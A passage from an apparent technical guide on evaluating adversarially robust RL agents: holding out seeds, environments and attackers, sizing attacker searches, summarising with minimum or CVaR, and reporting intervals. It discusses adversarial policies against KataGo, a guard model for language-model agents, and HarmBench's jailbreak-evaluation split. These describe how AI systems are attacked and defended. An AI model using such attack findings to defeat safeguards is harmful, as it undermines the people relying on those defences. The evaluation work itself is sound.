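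Vinitsky and colleagues used training seed 0 for every tuning run, then included it among the ten seeds (0 to 9) for their reported runs. They tried six settings on Hopper and HalfCheetah. If the settings were equally good and the standard deviation between runs were 300 points, the best of the six runs would score about 380 points above average. If retraining with seed 0 reproduced that run, it would raise the ten-run average by about 38 points. Using seeds 1 to 10 for the final runs would have avoided this.

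The choice of friction range can matter more than the choice of seeds. Domain randomisation came last on HalfCheetah with friction factors of 0.1 to 0.9, but it was the most robust method when Vinitsky and colleagues used a range of 0.5 to 1.5 instead. A developer should therefore set the range before seeing any scores, based on how much the real robot's friction is likely to vary.

### How many environments are enough?

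Eight test tasks can provide much less information than eight independent ones would. On Hopper, the three-attacker agents averaged between 2,080 and 2,240 in five tasks and about 600 in the other three, while domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 in all eight. The three low scores are probably due to a high-friction foot. They would match the tasks with that foot exactly if the results table has swapped the labels of its last two tasks, and it does print those two out of order.

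In that case the eight tasks amount to little more than two, and the near tie on Hopper depends on how many of each kind the researchers included. With four of each, domain randomisation would lead with an average of about 1,650 against 1,400. With six of the easier kind and two of the harder, the three-attacker agents would lead with about 1,790 against 1,630. The average for Ant is no more informative, since every method scored above 5,200 in four tasks and below 1,400 in the other four.

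More episodes in the same tasks wouldn't help. For one trained agent tested in V randomly chosen environments, with n episodes in each, the standard error of the average return is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{V n}}$$

where σ<sub>v</sub> is the standard deviation between environments and σ<sub>e</sub> the standard deviation between episodes in one environment. Suppose these are 400 and 600, and the developer can afford 1,000 episodes. With 125 episodes in each of eight environments, the standard error is about 143. With one episode in each of 1,000 environments, it is about 23.

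*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of the second kind. The researchers drew 1,000 terrains for a simulated two-legged walker, each defined by five parameters and a random seed, and ran each agent once on every terrain. This gives a precise average, but a single episode is weak evidence of how an agent performs on any particular terrain. Vinitsky and colleagues' few deliberately chosen tasks are better for finding out which change makes an agent fall, provided that the score for each task is reported, as it is in their paper's appendix.

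A developer with only a few environments may not be able to set any aside permanently. Patterson and colleagues suggest leave-one-out cross-validation. The developer chooses settings using all the environments except one, tests them on that one, and repeats this until she has left out each environment once. Her average score on the left-out environments estimates how well her way of choosing settings works in a new environment of the same class. It isn't the score of any single setting, because she may choose a different one in each round. Patterson and colleagues note that the procedure makes no sense for someone who cares about only one environment.

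### Splitting by scenario

Recent work on language-model agents holds out whole scenarios. In *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026), each scenario is a simulated software system with its own database and tools. The paper trains a guard, a second model that checks each action an agent proposes and can block it if it breaks a rule, such as a limit on transfers. The guard isn't a reinforcement learner, but it defends an agent that acts in an environment, and its developers faced the same problem of keeping tests separate.

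Shang and colleagues drew their training material from 698 scenarios and their tests from 254 others. Of the test scenarios, 187 belonged to groups that also supplied training material, and 67 did not. Training ran for ten rounds, in which an attacker wrote new requests and the guard learned from the results. The researchers tried out new attack strategies only in training scenarios and never used test cases to update the guard or the attacker's collection of strategies. They also removed cases that had the same rule, action and decisive details as a case in another split, since two scenarios can contain the same problem.

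Training reduced the share of successful attacks from 19.6% to 8.2% in the familiar groups and from 17.1% to 7.9% in the new ones. It also made the guard block more harmless episodes, up from 3.6% to 7.5% in the familiar groups. The similar results across familiar and new groups are encouraging, but they don't show that the guard can handle new kinds of rules, because all the scenarios use the same ten families of rules and Shang and colleagues defined the groups only by the scenarios' names.

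Shang and colleagues may have used test results to choose among three prompts for the guard, since they justify the choice with figures from the test table. Any effect on the published attack rate is probably small, because they chose the prompt for its results on other measures, and another prompt had a lower attack rate in the familiar groups before training.

Their evidence about the method is weaker than their evidence about the trained guard. Updating the attacker's collection during training, instead of leaving it fixed, reduced successful attacks in the familiar groups from 10.8% to 8.2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.3 to 4.1 percentage points, and the difference stayed significant when they resampled whole scenarios instead of single episodes. But they trained only one guard under each condition. The interval accounts for chance variation in the test cases but not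 in training, so a second pair of training runs could give a different result.

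## How should attackers be divided between selection and the final test?

A defence that works on new episodes, training runs and levels can still fail against an attacker that wasn't used to choose it, so the developer has to hold out attackers too. Unlike an episode, an attacker can be built after the defence is finished and fitted to that defence.

### Who may adapt to whom

The final attacker may adapt to the chosen defence. If the developer revises the defence after seeing that attacker, the reported score must come from a different test.

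An agent's robust return is its minimum expected return over all permitted attackers, so its expected return against any one of them can't be lower, however closely that attacker fits the agent's weaknesses. Searching harder for attackers therefore brings the estimate of robust return closer to the true value. But if the developer sees how the final attacker broke the agent and repairs the defence, that attacker becomes a validation attacker. The repair can move the estimate further from the true value, because the score against that attacker rises even if a slightly different one would still succeed.

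The developer should search for the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and then play that attacker on new ones, because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low.

A fixed list of attackers, reused on every defence, is too weak for a final test. It takes little compute to run, is easy to reproduce and can show that a defence is broken. But passing it is poor evidence of robustness, because the attackers were built for other agents. The developer should instead fix the search procedure in advance: the attack algorithms, the range of settings, the number of seeds, the training time for each attacker and the rule for picking the strongest. The developer then runs the same procedure against every defence, which produces different attackers for each one.

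### Agents that learned to beat a known attacker

The clearest evidence against frozen lists comes from two-player games, where the attacker controls the opposing player but cannot directly control what the agent observes.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a line behind a blocker. An ordinary blocker beat the runner in 47% of games. An adversary trained against that runner won 86%, although it had less than 3% of the runner's training steps. It stayed on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. When the researchers hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of games.

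They then trained the runner further against this adversary, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. If they had tested only against this frozen adversary, the defence would have looked successful. But new adversaries trained against the improved runner won at least as often as the first one had. These adversaries used a different trick, tripping the runner by lying in its way.

The extra training also made the runner worse at the ordinary game. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the normal blocker. Even when the researchers trained against both opponents, the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%. A validation suite should therefore include ordinary play.

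Go programs show the same pattern at a much higher level of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that captures a ring-shaped group of the opponent's stones. Amateur players can beat this adversary, but it won 97% of games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move. A visit is one step of look-ahead search.

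Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. For the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence. For the third, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. The table gives the attacker's win rate.

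| Defended agent | Older attacker | Attacker trained against the finished agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runner, retrained on the first adversary | about 10% | at least as high as before retraining |
| KataGo, trained on positions from the attack | 0% | 92% |
| KataGo, after nine rounds | under 5%, at 256 visits | 81%, at 512 visits |
| Vision transformer | 2.5%, at 512 visits | 78%, at 65,536 visits |

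The new attackers used far less computing power than the defence. The one that won 92% of games used 8% as much, and the one that won 81% used less than 5%. Most were variations on the ring attack that a human player would find no harder to handle. One worked differently, and won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give away two stones.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data, so those attackers were no longer a fair test. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker against the May 2024 version. This attacker won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The defence had made attacks harder, but a test with those two earlier attackers would have greatly overstated the improvement.

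The nine-round experiment also includes an example of a missed weakness. The attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were meant to beat. A developer comparing versions by these results would probably have chosen one of those three versions. Yet the ninth attacker beat every version, even when KataGo searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had become stuck during training and that those three versions were no more robust than the last version. The developer can reduce the risk of missing a weakness by starting several searches from different points. She can also try each attacker against every other candidate, which requires no further training.

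Some of the evidence is positive. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining an agent against its new adversaries made the agent substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms. This would be strong evidence of general robustness if those other adversaries had trained against the retrained agent. Any that trained against the old agent are frozen attackers, whichever algorithm produced them.

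There don't seem to be later published win rates against defended Go programs, but *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports that two of its training methods produced agents that did well against two kinds of learned attack. The attacks and the training methods use the same technique, so an unrelated attack would be a harder test. A third attack brought the reward to zero by sabotaging the attacker's own play, which doesn't show a weakness in the agent. Before running such a test, the developer has to decide which attackers' results will count.

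### Do strong attacker settings transfer between defences?

When attackers perturb observations, the developer must also decide whether to tune the attackers separately for each defence. Andam and colleagues tested this with 432 PA-AD settings and six defences. The settings were every combination of six learning rates for the attacker's policy, six for its value network, two activation functions, three levels of encouragement to explore and two limits on update size.

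To compare the lists of the 22 or so strongest settings against each defence, they used the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Here A and B are the lists for two defences. The numerator counts the settings on both lists, and the denominator counts the settings on at least one. Two identical lists score 1. Two lists of 22 with 11 settings in common score 11/33, or 0.33. Two lists of that length drawn at random would score about 0.03 on average. Andam and colleagues call the similarities between their six defences low and conclude that the best attacker settings don't transfer.

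Luck in training the attackers could explain part of this. If every defence had the same true ranking of settings, but luck contributed as much to each attacker's strength as its settings did, two lists would share only about 5 of their 22 settings, a similarity of about 0.14. Training the attackers twice against the same defence and comparing the two lists could separate luck from real differences between defences. Andam and colleagues trained each setting with three seeds in their main evaluation, so they may already have the data needed.

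If the lists really are unrelated, a suite tuned on one defence is a poor test of another. Suppose the developer keeps the 22 settings that were strongest against defence A and uses them to test defence B. For B, these settings are close to a random sample. There is about a 5% chance that they include the strongest setting against B, and about a 69% chance that they include any of the 22 strongest against B.

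Attack settings sometimes transfer. Gleave and colleagues tuned their adversaries on two other games and used the same settings against the retrained runner, which still lost. A single successful attack shows that a defence is broken, wherever the attack's settings came from. But if borrowed settings fail, the developer can't tell whether the defence is robust or the attacker is badly tuned, so she needs to search for new settings against that defence.

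### How much search is enough?

The result of a search for attackers depends on its budget, so the developer has to set the budget before the test and publish it with the score. Andam and colleagues note that earlier studies used roughly 30 to 200 learned attackers and often didn't report which settings they had searched. Their suite covers 432 PA-AD settings, 200 SA-RL settings and 144 Robust SARSA settings, with three seeds each, for a total of 2,328 attackers. Most of these trained for two million steps, as long as the defended agent. Together they used about 4.2 billion training steps against each agent, around 2,000 times the agent's own training. In Go, less than 5% of the defended agent's computing power was enough for a successful attack, so there is no standard ratio for developers to adopt.

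A smaller random search may be enough for validation. If the developer draws n attackers at random from a large pool, the chance of including at least one of the strongest 5% is

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

The chance that a random search includes at least one of the strongest 5% of attackers is 30% for 7 attackers, 51% for 14, 76% for 28 and 94% for 56. Andam and colleagues tried random searches of these four sizes with Robust SARSA against PA-ATLA agents. The larger searches came closer to the strongest attack from the full grid, but none found a stronger one. Random search therefore seems suitable for comparing many candidate defences, and the developer can save the full grid for the final test.

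With this arrangement, the score will usually drop from validation to test, both because the winning defence was lucky in validation and because the final attackers are stronger. To measure the effect of luck separately, the developer has to repeat the validation search against the winner with new seeds and new episodes. The difference between the two validation scores estimates how much luck inflated the first one, and any further drop under the full grid comes mostly from the stronger search.

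The developer must also fix the defended agent's run-time settings before the final test. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round version of KataGo at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. A developer who chose the number of visits after seeing these results could report near-perfect robustness. Yet the ninth-round attacker won 42% of games against the same agent at 65,536 visits, after training with about a quarter of the agent's computing power.

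The search plan should also state what the attacker can access. Gleave and colleagues let their adversaries observe only the victim's actions, while Tseng and colleagues let theirs query the victim's network but not read its weights. PA-AD needs gradients from the network. A defence that withstands attackers who see only the victim's actions may fail against those who can query the network or use its gradients.

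Stopping the search for an attacker early because the defence's score still looks good is a form of selection on the test. Searching longer than planned is less harmful, since a stronger attacker only brings the estimate closer to the robust return. But the comparison becomes unfair if the developer extends the search against a rival defence and not against her own.

If the final attacker breaks the defence, the developer may repair it and start again, but the same search procedure is a weaker test the second time. If the procedure finds each break with probability 0.8, as in the earlier example, there is about a 67% chance that at least one of five successive breakable versions will pass. The developer should therefore report how many versions she tested and use a new kind of attacker on any version that passes.

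### New seeds, new settings or a new kind of attacker

The final test can use attackers with different seeds, different settings or an entirely different method from those used for selection. In each case, the final-test attackers should train against the finished agent.

| New in the final attack | Claim that a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Seeds | The agent withstands this attack at these settings, and not only the copies used for selection |
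| Seeds and settings | It withstands this attack when someone tunes it within the searched range |
| The kind of attacker | It has some protection against attacks that the developer didn't use to choose it |

Even the last claim falls short of saying that the agent's robust return is high, because no test includes every permitted attacker.

New attackers can do a lot of damage even when they are of a kind the agent has trained against. SA-ATLA trains an agent against a series of SA-RL attackers. When Andam and colleagues trained new SA-RL attackers against the finished agents, the most damaging reduced the return from 5,401 to 343 on HalfCheetah, from 3,261 to 1,452 on Hopper and from 6,132 to 379 on Walker2d. It is unclear how much of the drop came from facing new attackers, because they don't report the agents' returns against the training attackers, and the final search was far more thorough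 than the attacks in training.

We can use the same results to imitate a test with a new kind of attacker. Andam and colleagues used three kinds of attack, so we can hide one, choose the defence with the highest minimum under the other two, and then reveal the hidden attack. Hiding each attack in turn for each of the three robots gives nine cases. The hidden attack didn't lower the chosen defence's minimum in five cases, and lowered it by less than 50 points in two. In the other two, both on Walker2d, the minimum fell by 1,034 and 2,113 points.

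The largest drop occurs when Robust SARSA is the hidden attack:

| Defence on Walker2d | SA-RL | PA-AD | Robust SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Advis | 2,155 | 3,620 | 3,190 |

A developer who used only SA-RL and PA-AD would choose PA-ATLA and expect a return of at least 3,737. Robust SARSA cuts the return to 1,624, below Advis's lowest score of 2,155. With 1,000 episodes per score, noise can't explain the difference. PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD attackers, so it may have learned to resist attackers that plan in a similar way. But on HalfCheetah, PA-ATLA did better under Robust SARSA than under the other two attacks, so this explanation doesn't hold everywhere.

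These nine cases probably understate the danger of a truly new attack, because Andam and colleagues had used all three kinds of attack to choose each defence's settings. The hidden attack had therefore already influenced the agents.

Holding out a kind of attacker also leaves the developer with less information for choosing a defence. On Walker2d, hiding Robust SARSA would lead her to a defence whose lowest score is 531 points below the best available. She could instead rotate the hidden attack, as in leave-one-out testing of environments, and then make her final choice using all three attacks. The rotation would estimate how well her way of choosing copes with an unfamiliar attack, but she would have no unused kind left for testing the defence she chose.

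The kind of attack held out for the final test should work differently from those used for selection. A defence that makes the agent's gradients useless could withstand both Robust SARSA and PA-AD, so SA-RL, which doesn't need those gradients, is a better final test. If selection uses only SA-RL, a gradient attack is more informative to hold out.

### HarmBench's separate requests and judges

*HarmBench* (2024), a public benchmark for language-model safety, uses a related split. It measures how often automated attacks get a model to comply with harmful requests (called behaviours), with 100 behaviours for validation and 410 for testing. The validation set contains 40 standard requests, 20 that come with context, 20 for copyrighted text and 20 that include images.

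A second model, the classifier, reads each response and judges whether the attack succeeded. HarmBench provides separate classifiers for validation and testing, so that developers can't tune an attack or a defence to the test classifier's mistakes. Its rules reserve the test behaviours and the test classifier for evaluation. The validation classifier agrees with human labels 88.6% of the time, and the test classifier 93.2%. The paper also reports 51 errors for the validation classifier and 41 for the test classifier, but these counts can't match both percentages if both classifiers judged the same number of responses.

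The validation and test classifiers that serve as judges aren't fully independent. They start from different base models, but the validation classifier was trained on half of the test classifier's training data, so both may make the same errors. A second judge is useful when a learned model scores the agent's behaviour. A simulated robot doesn't need one, because the simulator computes the reward.

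HarmBench's official split divides requests and judges, but not attack methods. A developer could therefore train a defence against one attack method on the validation requests and test it against the same method on the test requests. A good test score would then be evidence that the defence works on new requests. To support a claim about new attack methods, the developer would still need to hold one out.

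*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised benchmark. It isn't clear that any single benchmark has replaced it.

### Minimum, mean or the worst few

Once the attackers have run, the developer has to reduce many returns to one number for each defence. Between the minimum and the mean lies the average over the worst fraction α of attackers, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). If there are m attackers and x<sub>(1)</sub> is the lowest return, x<sub>(2)</sub> the next lowest and so on, then

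$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} x_{(j)}, \qquad k = \alpha m$$

when αm is a whole number. With k = 1 this is the minimum, and with k = m it is the mean.

Suppose three defences each face 20 attackers:

| Defence | Returns | Minimum | CVaR, worst 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 once, 2,000 nineteen times | 200 | 1,100 | **1,910** |
| B | 1,000 every time | **1,000** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
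| C | 900 once, 1,600 nineteen times | 900 | **1,250** | 1,565 |

Each defence wins under one of the summaries. Real scores can also give a different ranking under each summary. When Andam and colleagues trained agents with A3C on Hopper, SA-Reg had a higher minimum score than RADIAL, 992 against 955. RADIAL had the higher average over the worst 5% of attackers, 1,016 against 999.

The mean and CVaR also depend on how many weak attackers are in the suite. Suppose the developer adds 20 attackers that are no stronger than the weaker ones already in it, so that A earns 2,000 against each of them, B 1,000 and C 1,600. The worst 10% now covers four attackers instead of two. A's CVaR rises to 1,550 and C's to 1,425, so A overtakes C, although neither defence has changed. The minimum for each defence stays the same.

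The size of each search grid therefore affects the result. PA-AD attackers make up 56% of Andam and colleagues' suite and Robust SARSA attackers only 19%, because the PA-AD grid is larger. A summary over the pooled suite therefore gives more weight to weaknesses that PA-AD finds. The developer can avoid this by computing CVaR separately for each kind of attacker and using the lowest value.

The right summary depends on which attacker the agent will face. An attacker who can try many settings and keep the most damaging one will push the return close to the minimum, so a claim about robust return needs the minimum in the final test. The mean describes an attacker who picks one setting from the suite at random. Andam and colleagues recommend a small α where rare failures are unacceptable and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attacks also matters.

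CVaR is less noisy than the minimum, which helps when choosing among similar candidates. With 100 equally strong attackers whose average returns each have an independent standard error of 95, the minimum has a standard deviation of about 41, and the average of the worst five has one of about 23. But CVaR can hide a single severe weakness. If one attacker in 100 cuts the return from 3,000 to 500 and the rest have no effect, the average of the worst five is still 2,500. The developer could therefore reject every candidate whose minimum is below a fixed floor and rank the others by CVaR, as long as she sets the floor and α before seeing any scores.

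## How is a clean selection carried out, step by step?

Separate episodes, training runs and attackers help only if the developer uses them in the right order. If she changes the defence because of a test result, her test seeds become validation seeds. In the procedure below, she therefore makes each choice before producing the scores that could sway it.

### The nine steps

1. State the claim, including the environment, the attack budget and what the attacker can access. Specify whether it is about one trained agent or about a training method. A developer who leaves this open can later pick whichever claim her scores happen to support.
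2. List every candidate and its tuning budget. Give rival defences as many settings, training runs and attackers as the new one. This removes most of the head start that extra tuning gives a method.
3. Fix the selection score and a floor for the return without attack. The score could be each agent's lowest return under any validation attacker, averaged over the training runs. The floor could be 90% of an undefended agent's return. Fixing both now stops the developer from choosing the summary or cut-off that favours her own method.
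4. Run all candidates on the same validation episodes, search for attackers against each in the same way, and choose the highest score among those above the floor. This step creates selection inflation, so its scores serve only to make the choice.
5. Freeze the choice. Save the training recipe, the rule for picking a checkpoint, the settings of any filter and the plan for the final attacker search. This prevents the developer from fitting the defence to the attackers that will test it.
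6. If the claim is about a method, retrain the winner and the baseline on unused training seeds. This removes the luck in the original training runs. If the claim is about one agent, keep that agent and go on to step 7.
7. Search for strong attackers against each frozen agent, with a fixed budget. This reduces the overstatement that comes from weak or missing attackers, and the fixed budget stops the developer from ending the search while the score still looks good.
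8. Re-run the strongest attacker found for each agent on fresh episodes. This removes the downward bias of taking the lowest of many noisy averages. With 400 equally strong attackers, 50 episodes each and a standard deviation of 600, that bias would be about 250 points.
9. Report the result once, whatever it is. Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is 300. A developer who repeats steps 6 to 8 three times with ten runs each, and reports the best result, adds about 80 points of new inflation.

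Even after all nine steps, the developer may have chosen the wrong candidate in step 4, and the search in step 7 may have missed an attack that breaks the agent.

### Choosing settings, then running them again

Steps 4 and 6 are a version of the two-stage method in Patterson and colleagues' 2023 guide. A researcher first tries every setting on a few training runs and picks the best. She then reruns only that setting on new seeds, usually with many more runs, and reports the average of the new runs alone. Patterson and colleagues call this a reasonable place to start and much better than tuning in a single stage or by hand.

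One of their reservations is that the method wastes computing time, because the researcher throws away all the runs from the first stage. They propose a bootstrapped version that keeps them. The researcher trains, say, ten agents with each setting. For each setting, she draws ten scores at random from that setting's ten, with replacement, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. She averages each setting's draw, records the highest average, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recorded averages shows how much the best score depends on luck.

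The mean of those recorded values is a biased score, though. Suppose ten settings are equally good and the standard deviation between training runs is 300. The highest of the ten original averages would be about 146 points too high on average. The bootstrapped figure would be about 201 points too high, because the random draws add noise to already noisy averages. Patterson and colleagues offer the method as a way to overcome maximisation bias, but in this case it makes the bias worse. The plain two-stage method is therefore safer for a published score.

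### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has ten candidates and trains three agents with each. She attacks every agent with 20 attackers for 50 episodes each. She then retrains the winner and one baseline, such as the best setting of a rival defence, ten times each. For each of these 20 new agents, she searches over 400 attackers, then runs 1,000 fresh episodes against the strongest one found.

| Stage | Agents | Attackers per agent | Episodes per attacker | Total episodes |
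|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30,000 |
| Final attacker search | 20 | 400 | 50 | 400,000 |
| Final score | 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |

Training the attackers takes about 97% of the plan's total steps. Andam and colleagues trained each SA-RL and PA-AD attacker for two million steps. At that rate, the plan's 8,600 attackers need 17.2 billion steps. The plan's 450,000 episodes add at most 450 million steps, at up to 1,000 steps each, and training the 50 agents adds 100 million.

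A research group could run the plan above in a little over three days on a machine with 64 processor cores, using roughly 5,100 CPU-hours. This estimate is based on Andam and colleagues, who needed about 8,292 CPU-hours per environment to run the final attacks on their six methods. It assumes they attacked one agent per method, in which case each attacker took about 36 minutes, including its 1,000 evaluation episodes. If their figure covers three agents per method, the plan would take a third of that time.

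Keeping the test separate accounts for very little of this computation. The 20,000 fresh episodes take at most 20 million steps, about 0.1% of the total, and retraining the 20 agents takes another 40 million. The attacker search takes far more, but a convincing robustness test needs it anyway. Retraining multiplies the search, though, because every new agent needs its own attackers.

A developer who doesn't have enough computing time for the full plan can make a smaller claim. A claim about one trained agent needs a search against that agent only, which would take about 240 CPU-hours for 400 attackers. She could also keep all 20 agents, draw 56 random attackers for each, and state that the search was small, which would take about 660 CPU-hours. Dropping the fresh episodes would save almost no computing time. Patterson and colleagues similarly advise choosing a question that suits the available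 computing power rather than running a flawed experiment because it needs less computation.

### Dropping weak candidates early

In the budget above, validation uses only 600 of the 8,600 attackers, so dropping candidates early would save little. Dropping them early matters more with a large grid. At the same rate, the 135 settings that Andam and colleagues probably tried for Advis would need 8,100 validation attackers, slightly more than the final search uses. Andam and colleagues dealt with this by discarding weak agents in stages before running the full suite.

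Another way to save time is to stop training weak candidates early. The DEHB tuner does this with an elimination rule called HyperBand, and Eimer and colleagues let its shortest runs last only one hundredth of the full training time. They found that, averaged over several seeds, good settings tended to learn quickly and bad ones to decay early, which supports early stopping. But the learning curves of individual seeds often crossed, and some runs collapsed partway through.

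Early stopping is riskier for robust training. Andam and colleagues gradually raise the attack budget from zero to its full value at 75% of the training steps. If the increase is linear, an agent that stops halfway has trained against perturbations of at most two thirds of the full size, so its robust return at that point may not reliably predict its final rank. A developer who trains this way should use fewer training runs or attackers instead and let each agent finish.

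She could, for example, divide her 30 validation runs unevenly among the ten candidates. She trains one agent with each candidate and drops the worst five. She trains two more agents with each survivor, keeps the best two candidates, and trains five more agents with each of those. Each finalist then has eight runs, instead of the three it would get from an even split. With a standard deviation of 300 between runs, this lowers the standard error of a finalist's average from 173 to 106.

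The first cut can eliminate the best candidate. If one candidate is truly 300 points better than nine equal others, ranking them on a single run each will put it in the bottom five about 18% of the time. A more cautious developer would drop only two or three candidates at that stage. She should also put the rival defence through the same schedule. Elimination doesn't remove selection inflation from the finalists' scores, so she still needs steps 5 to 9.

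### Choosing a small set of tests

A developer can also save time by running fewer tests on each candidate. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) introduced RPOSST, which picks a few test cases from a large pool so that scores on the few stay close to scores on the whole pool. In the paper's experiments, a test case is usually a match against a particular opponent.

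RPOSST starts from a table of results, in which A<sub>ij</sub> is the score of policy j on test case i. The policies in this table are called tuning policies, and they stand in for the policies the developer will want to test later. The full score of a policy is a weighted average over the pool, with weights w<sub>i</sub>. The short test uses a small set τ of m test cases with its own weights v<sub>i</sub>. Its error for policy j is

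$$\Big|\sum_{i \in \tau} v_i A_{ij} \;-\; \sum_{i} w_i A_{ij}\Big|$$

The method treats the choice of τ and v as a game. One player proposes weights for every possible set of m test cases. An opponent then picks the tuning policies and full-pool weights that maximise the short test's error. The first player shifts weight towards the test cases that would have reduced the error, and the game repeats. The developer decides how much the opponent should concentrate on the worst cases. Morrill and colleagues had it concentrate on the worst 1%.

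They proved that the result approaches the best possible short test. In the version used in their experiments, the error on the chosen worst cases after T rounds exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most an amount proportional to √(m/T). This guarantee applies to the tuning policies, and extends to later policies only if the tuning policies cover them, which in the paper means that every later policy is a mixture of tuning policies. A new kind of defence could easily produce a policy that isn't such a mixture.

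Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on a toy passing game, results from two computer poker competitions, and the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They repeatedly hid some policies, built a short test from the others, and measured its error on the hidden ones. When the test had two cases and a fifth of the policies were hidden, RPOSST roughly matched or beat five simpler selection rules, especially on the policies that were hardest to score. In a larger version of the toy game, it built its tests from 20 policies and was almost always among the best methods on the other 480.

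The racing pool had 46 opponents. When the score was the win rate, RPOSST chose the same two opponents in 90% of the repetitions. One won about half its races, according to Morrill and colleagues. The other was weaker and separated the worst policies from the rest. The same three policies came out strongest in these two races as in all 46. However, this agreement is only one example, and the short tests had larger errors when the score also penalised collisions.

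RPOSST is less suited to robust returns because it reproduces a weighted average, which can hide a single successful attack. Its test cases also stay fixed, whereas an attacker should adapt to each new agent. A developer could use attacker settings as the test cases and retrain the attackers for each agent, but Morrill and colleagues didn't test this, and the strongest settings seem to differ between defences.

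RPOSST also needs the full table of results for the tuning policies before it saves any work. A developer with ten candidates might have to test most of them in full to build that table. She would gain more if she had hundreds of checkpoints to compare. Even then, RPOSST belongs in step 4, and the final test still needs the full attacker search.

### An interval over training runs

At the end of step 8, the developer has one score for each retrained agent. To make a claim about the method, she should calculate the uncertainty from those scores, because the training runs are the independent units. Even a thousand episodes of one agent are all affected by the same chance variation in its training run.

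Let M<sub>1</sub>, …, M<sub>n</sub> be the final scores of n training runs, M̄ their average and s their standard deviation, calculated with n − 1 in the denominator. A 95% confidence interval for the method's average score is

$$\bar{M} \;\pm\; t_n \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier t<sub>n</sub> comes from Student's t-distribution and is larger when there are few runs. Patterson and colleagues give 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten.

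Suppose the ten retrained agents score 1,490, 1,090, 1,690, 840, 1,310, 1,590, 1,230, 1,740, 1,020 and 1,400. The average is 1,340 and the standard deviation is about 298, so the interval is 1,340 ± 213. If the developer instead treated the 10,000 episodes, which have a standard deviation of 600 within each agent, as independent, she would report about 1,340 ± 13, an interval sixteen times too narrow. With only three runs and the same standard deviation across agents, the correct interval would be about ±740, too wide to distinguish between most defences.

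The t-interval assumes that the scores are roughly normally distributed. Patterson and colleagues recommend using a bootstrap interval by default and switching to the t-interval only after checking the distribution. To compute the bootstrap interval, the developer draws ten scores with replacement from the original ten, averages them, repeats this 10,000 times, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. She must draw whole training runs, because drawing single episodes would make the interval too narrow again.

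Neither interval can account for failures that the sample doesn't contain. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, about 5% of DQN's training runs on a task called PuddleWorld ended very badly. A sample of ten runs contains no such failures about 60% of the time, which makes the average look too high and the spread too small. Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example and about 30 for an accurate average. They also warn against taking the interquartile mean over runs just to get by with fewer runs, because it discards the worst quarter, which for a defended agent may be the runs that collapse under attack.

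Someone who plans to train only one agent needs to know how widely single runs vary. Patterson and colleagues suggest a tolerance interval, which estimates the range that holds a given share of agents. A simple one-sided version uses the lowest score, L, from n runs. The developer can be 95% confident that a share of at least 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> of future runs would score L or higher. In the example, L is 840 and the share is about 74%. She would need 29 runs to raise the share to 90%.

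When comparing two defences, the developer should calculate one interval for the difference between them, because two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear. Suppose the winner leads the baseline by 250 points, each with ten runs and a standard deviation of 298. If the runs are independent, the interval for the difference is 250 ± 280, so the lead could be due to chance.

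Pairing the runs by seed may narrow the interval. The developer subtracts the baseline's score from the winner's for each seed and applies the formula above to the ten differences. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, the interval becomes 250 ± 213, which excludes zero, but if they are uncorrelated, it widens slightly to 250 ± 301. Patterson and colleagues advise setting separate seeds for the agent and the environment, because with one shared seed, networks of different sizes use different amounts of random numbers, so the environment then starts in a different state for each.

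Comparing a defence with several baselines requires wider intervals, because each comparison adds another chance that the defence will appear better by luck. With five baselines, the simplest correction is to use 99% intervals instead of 95% intervals. For ten paired runs, this raises the t multiplier from 2.262 to 3.250.

### What a paper has to disclose

Eimer and colleagues ask researchers to report the tuning seeds, the test seeds and exactly how they chose their settings. Their checklist covers the range searched for each setting, the score used for tuning, the tuning budget and the final settings. It also covers whether every method had the same budget and, where methods share a setting, the same range. A researcher who takes settings from earlier work should report where they came from and how they were tuned, and should preferably tune again if that information is missing.

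The checklist recommends at least five tuning seeds. In the budget above, going from three runs per candidate to five would add 400 attackers, or about 5%. Five seeds didn't reliably beat three in small experiments by Eimer and colleagues, so the number is a rule of thumb. They set a good example of disclosure in their robot experiments by reporting that they tuned on seeds 0 to 4 and tested on seeds 5 to 14, so readers can see that the two sets don't overlap.

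That checklist doesn't cover attackers. For a robust agent, a reader needs to know:

- whether the claim is about one trained agent or about a method, and which attack budget and attacker access it assumes
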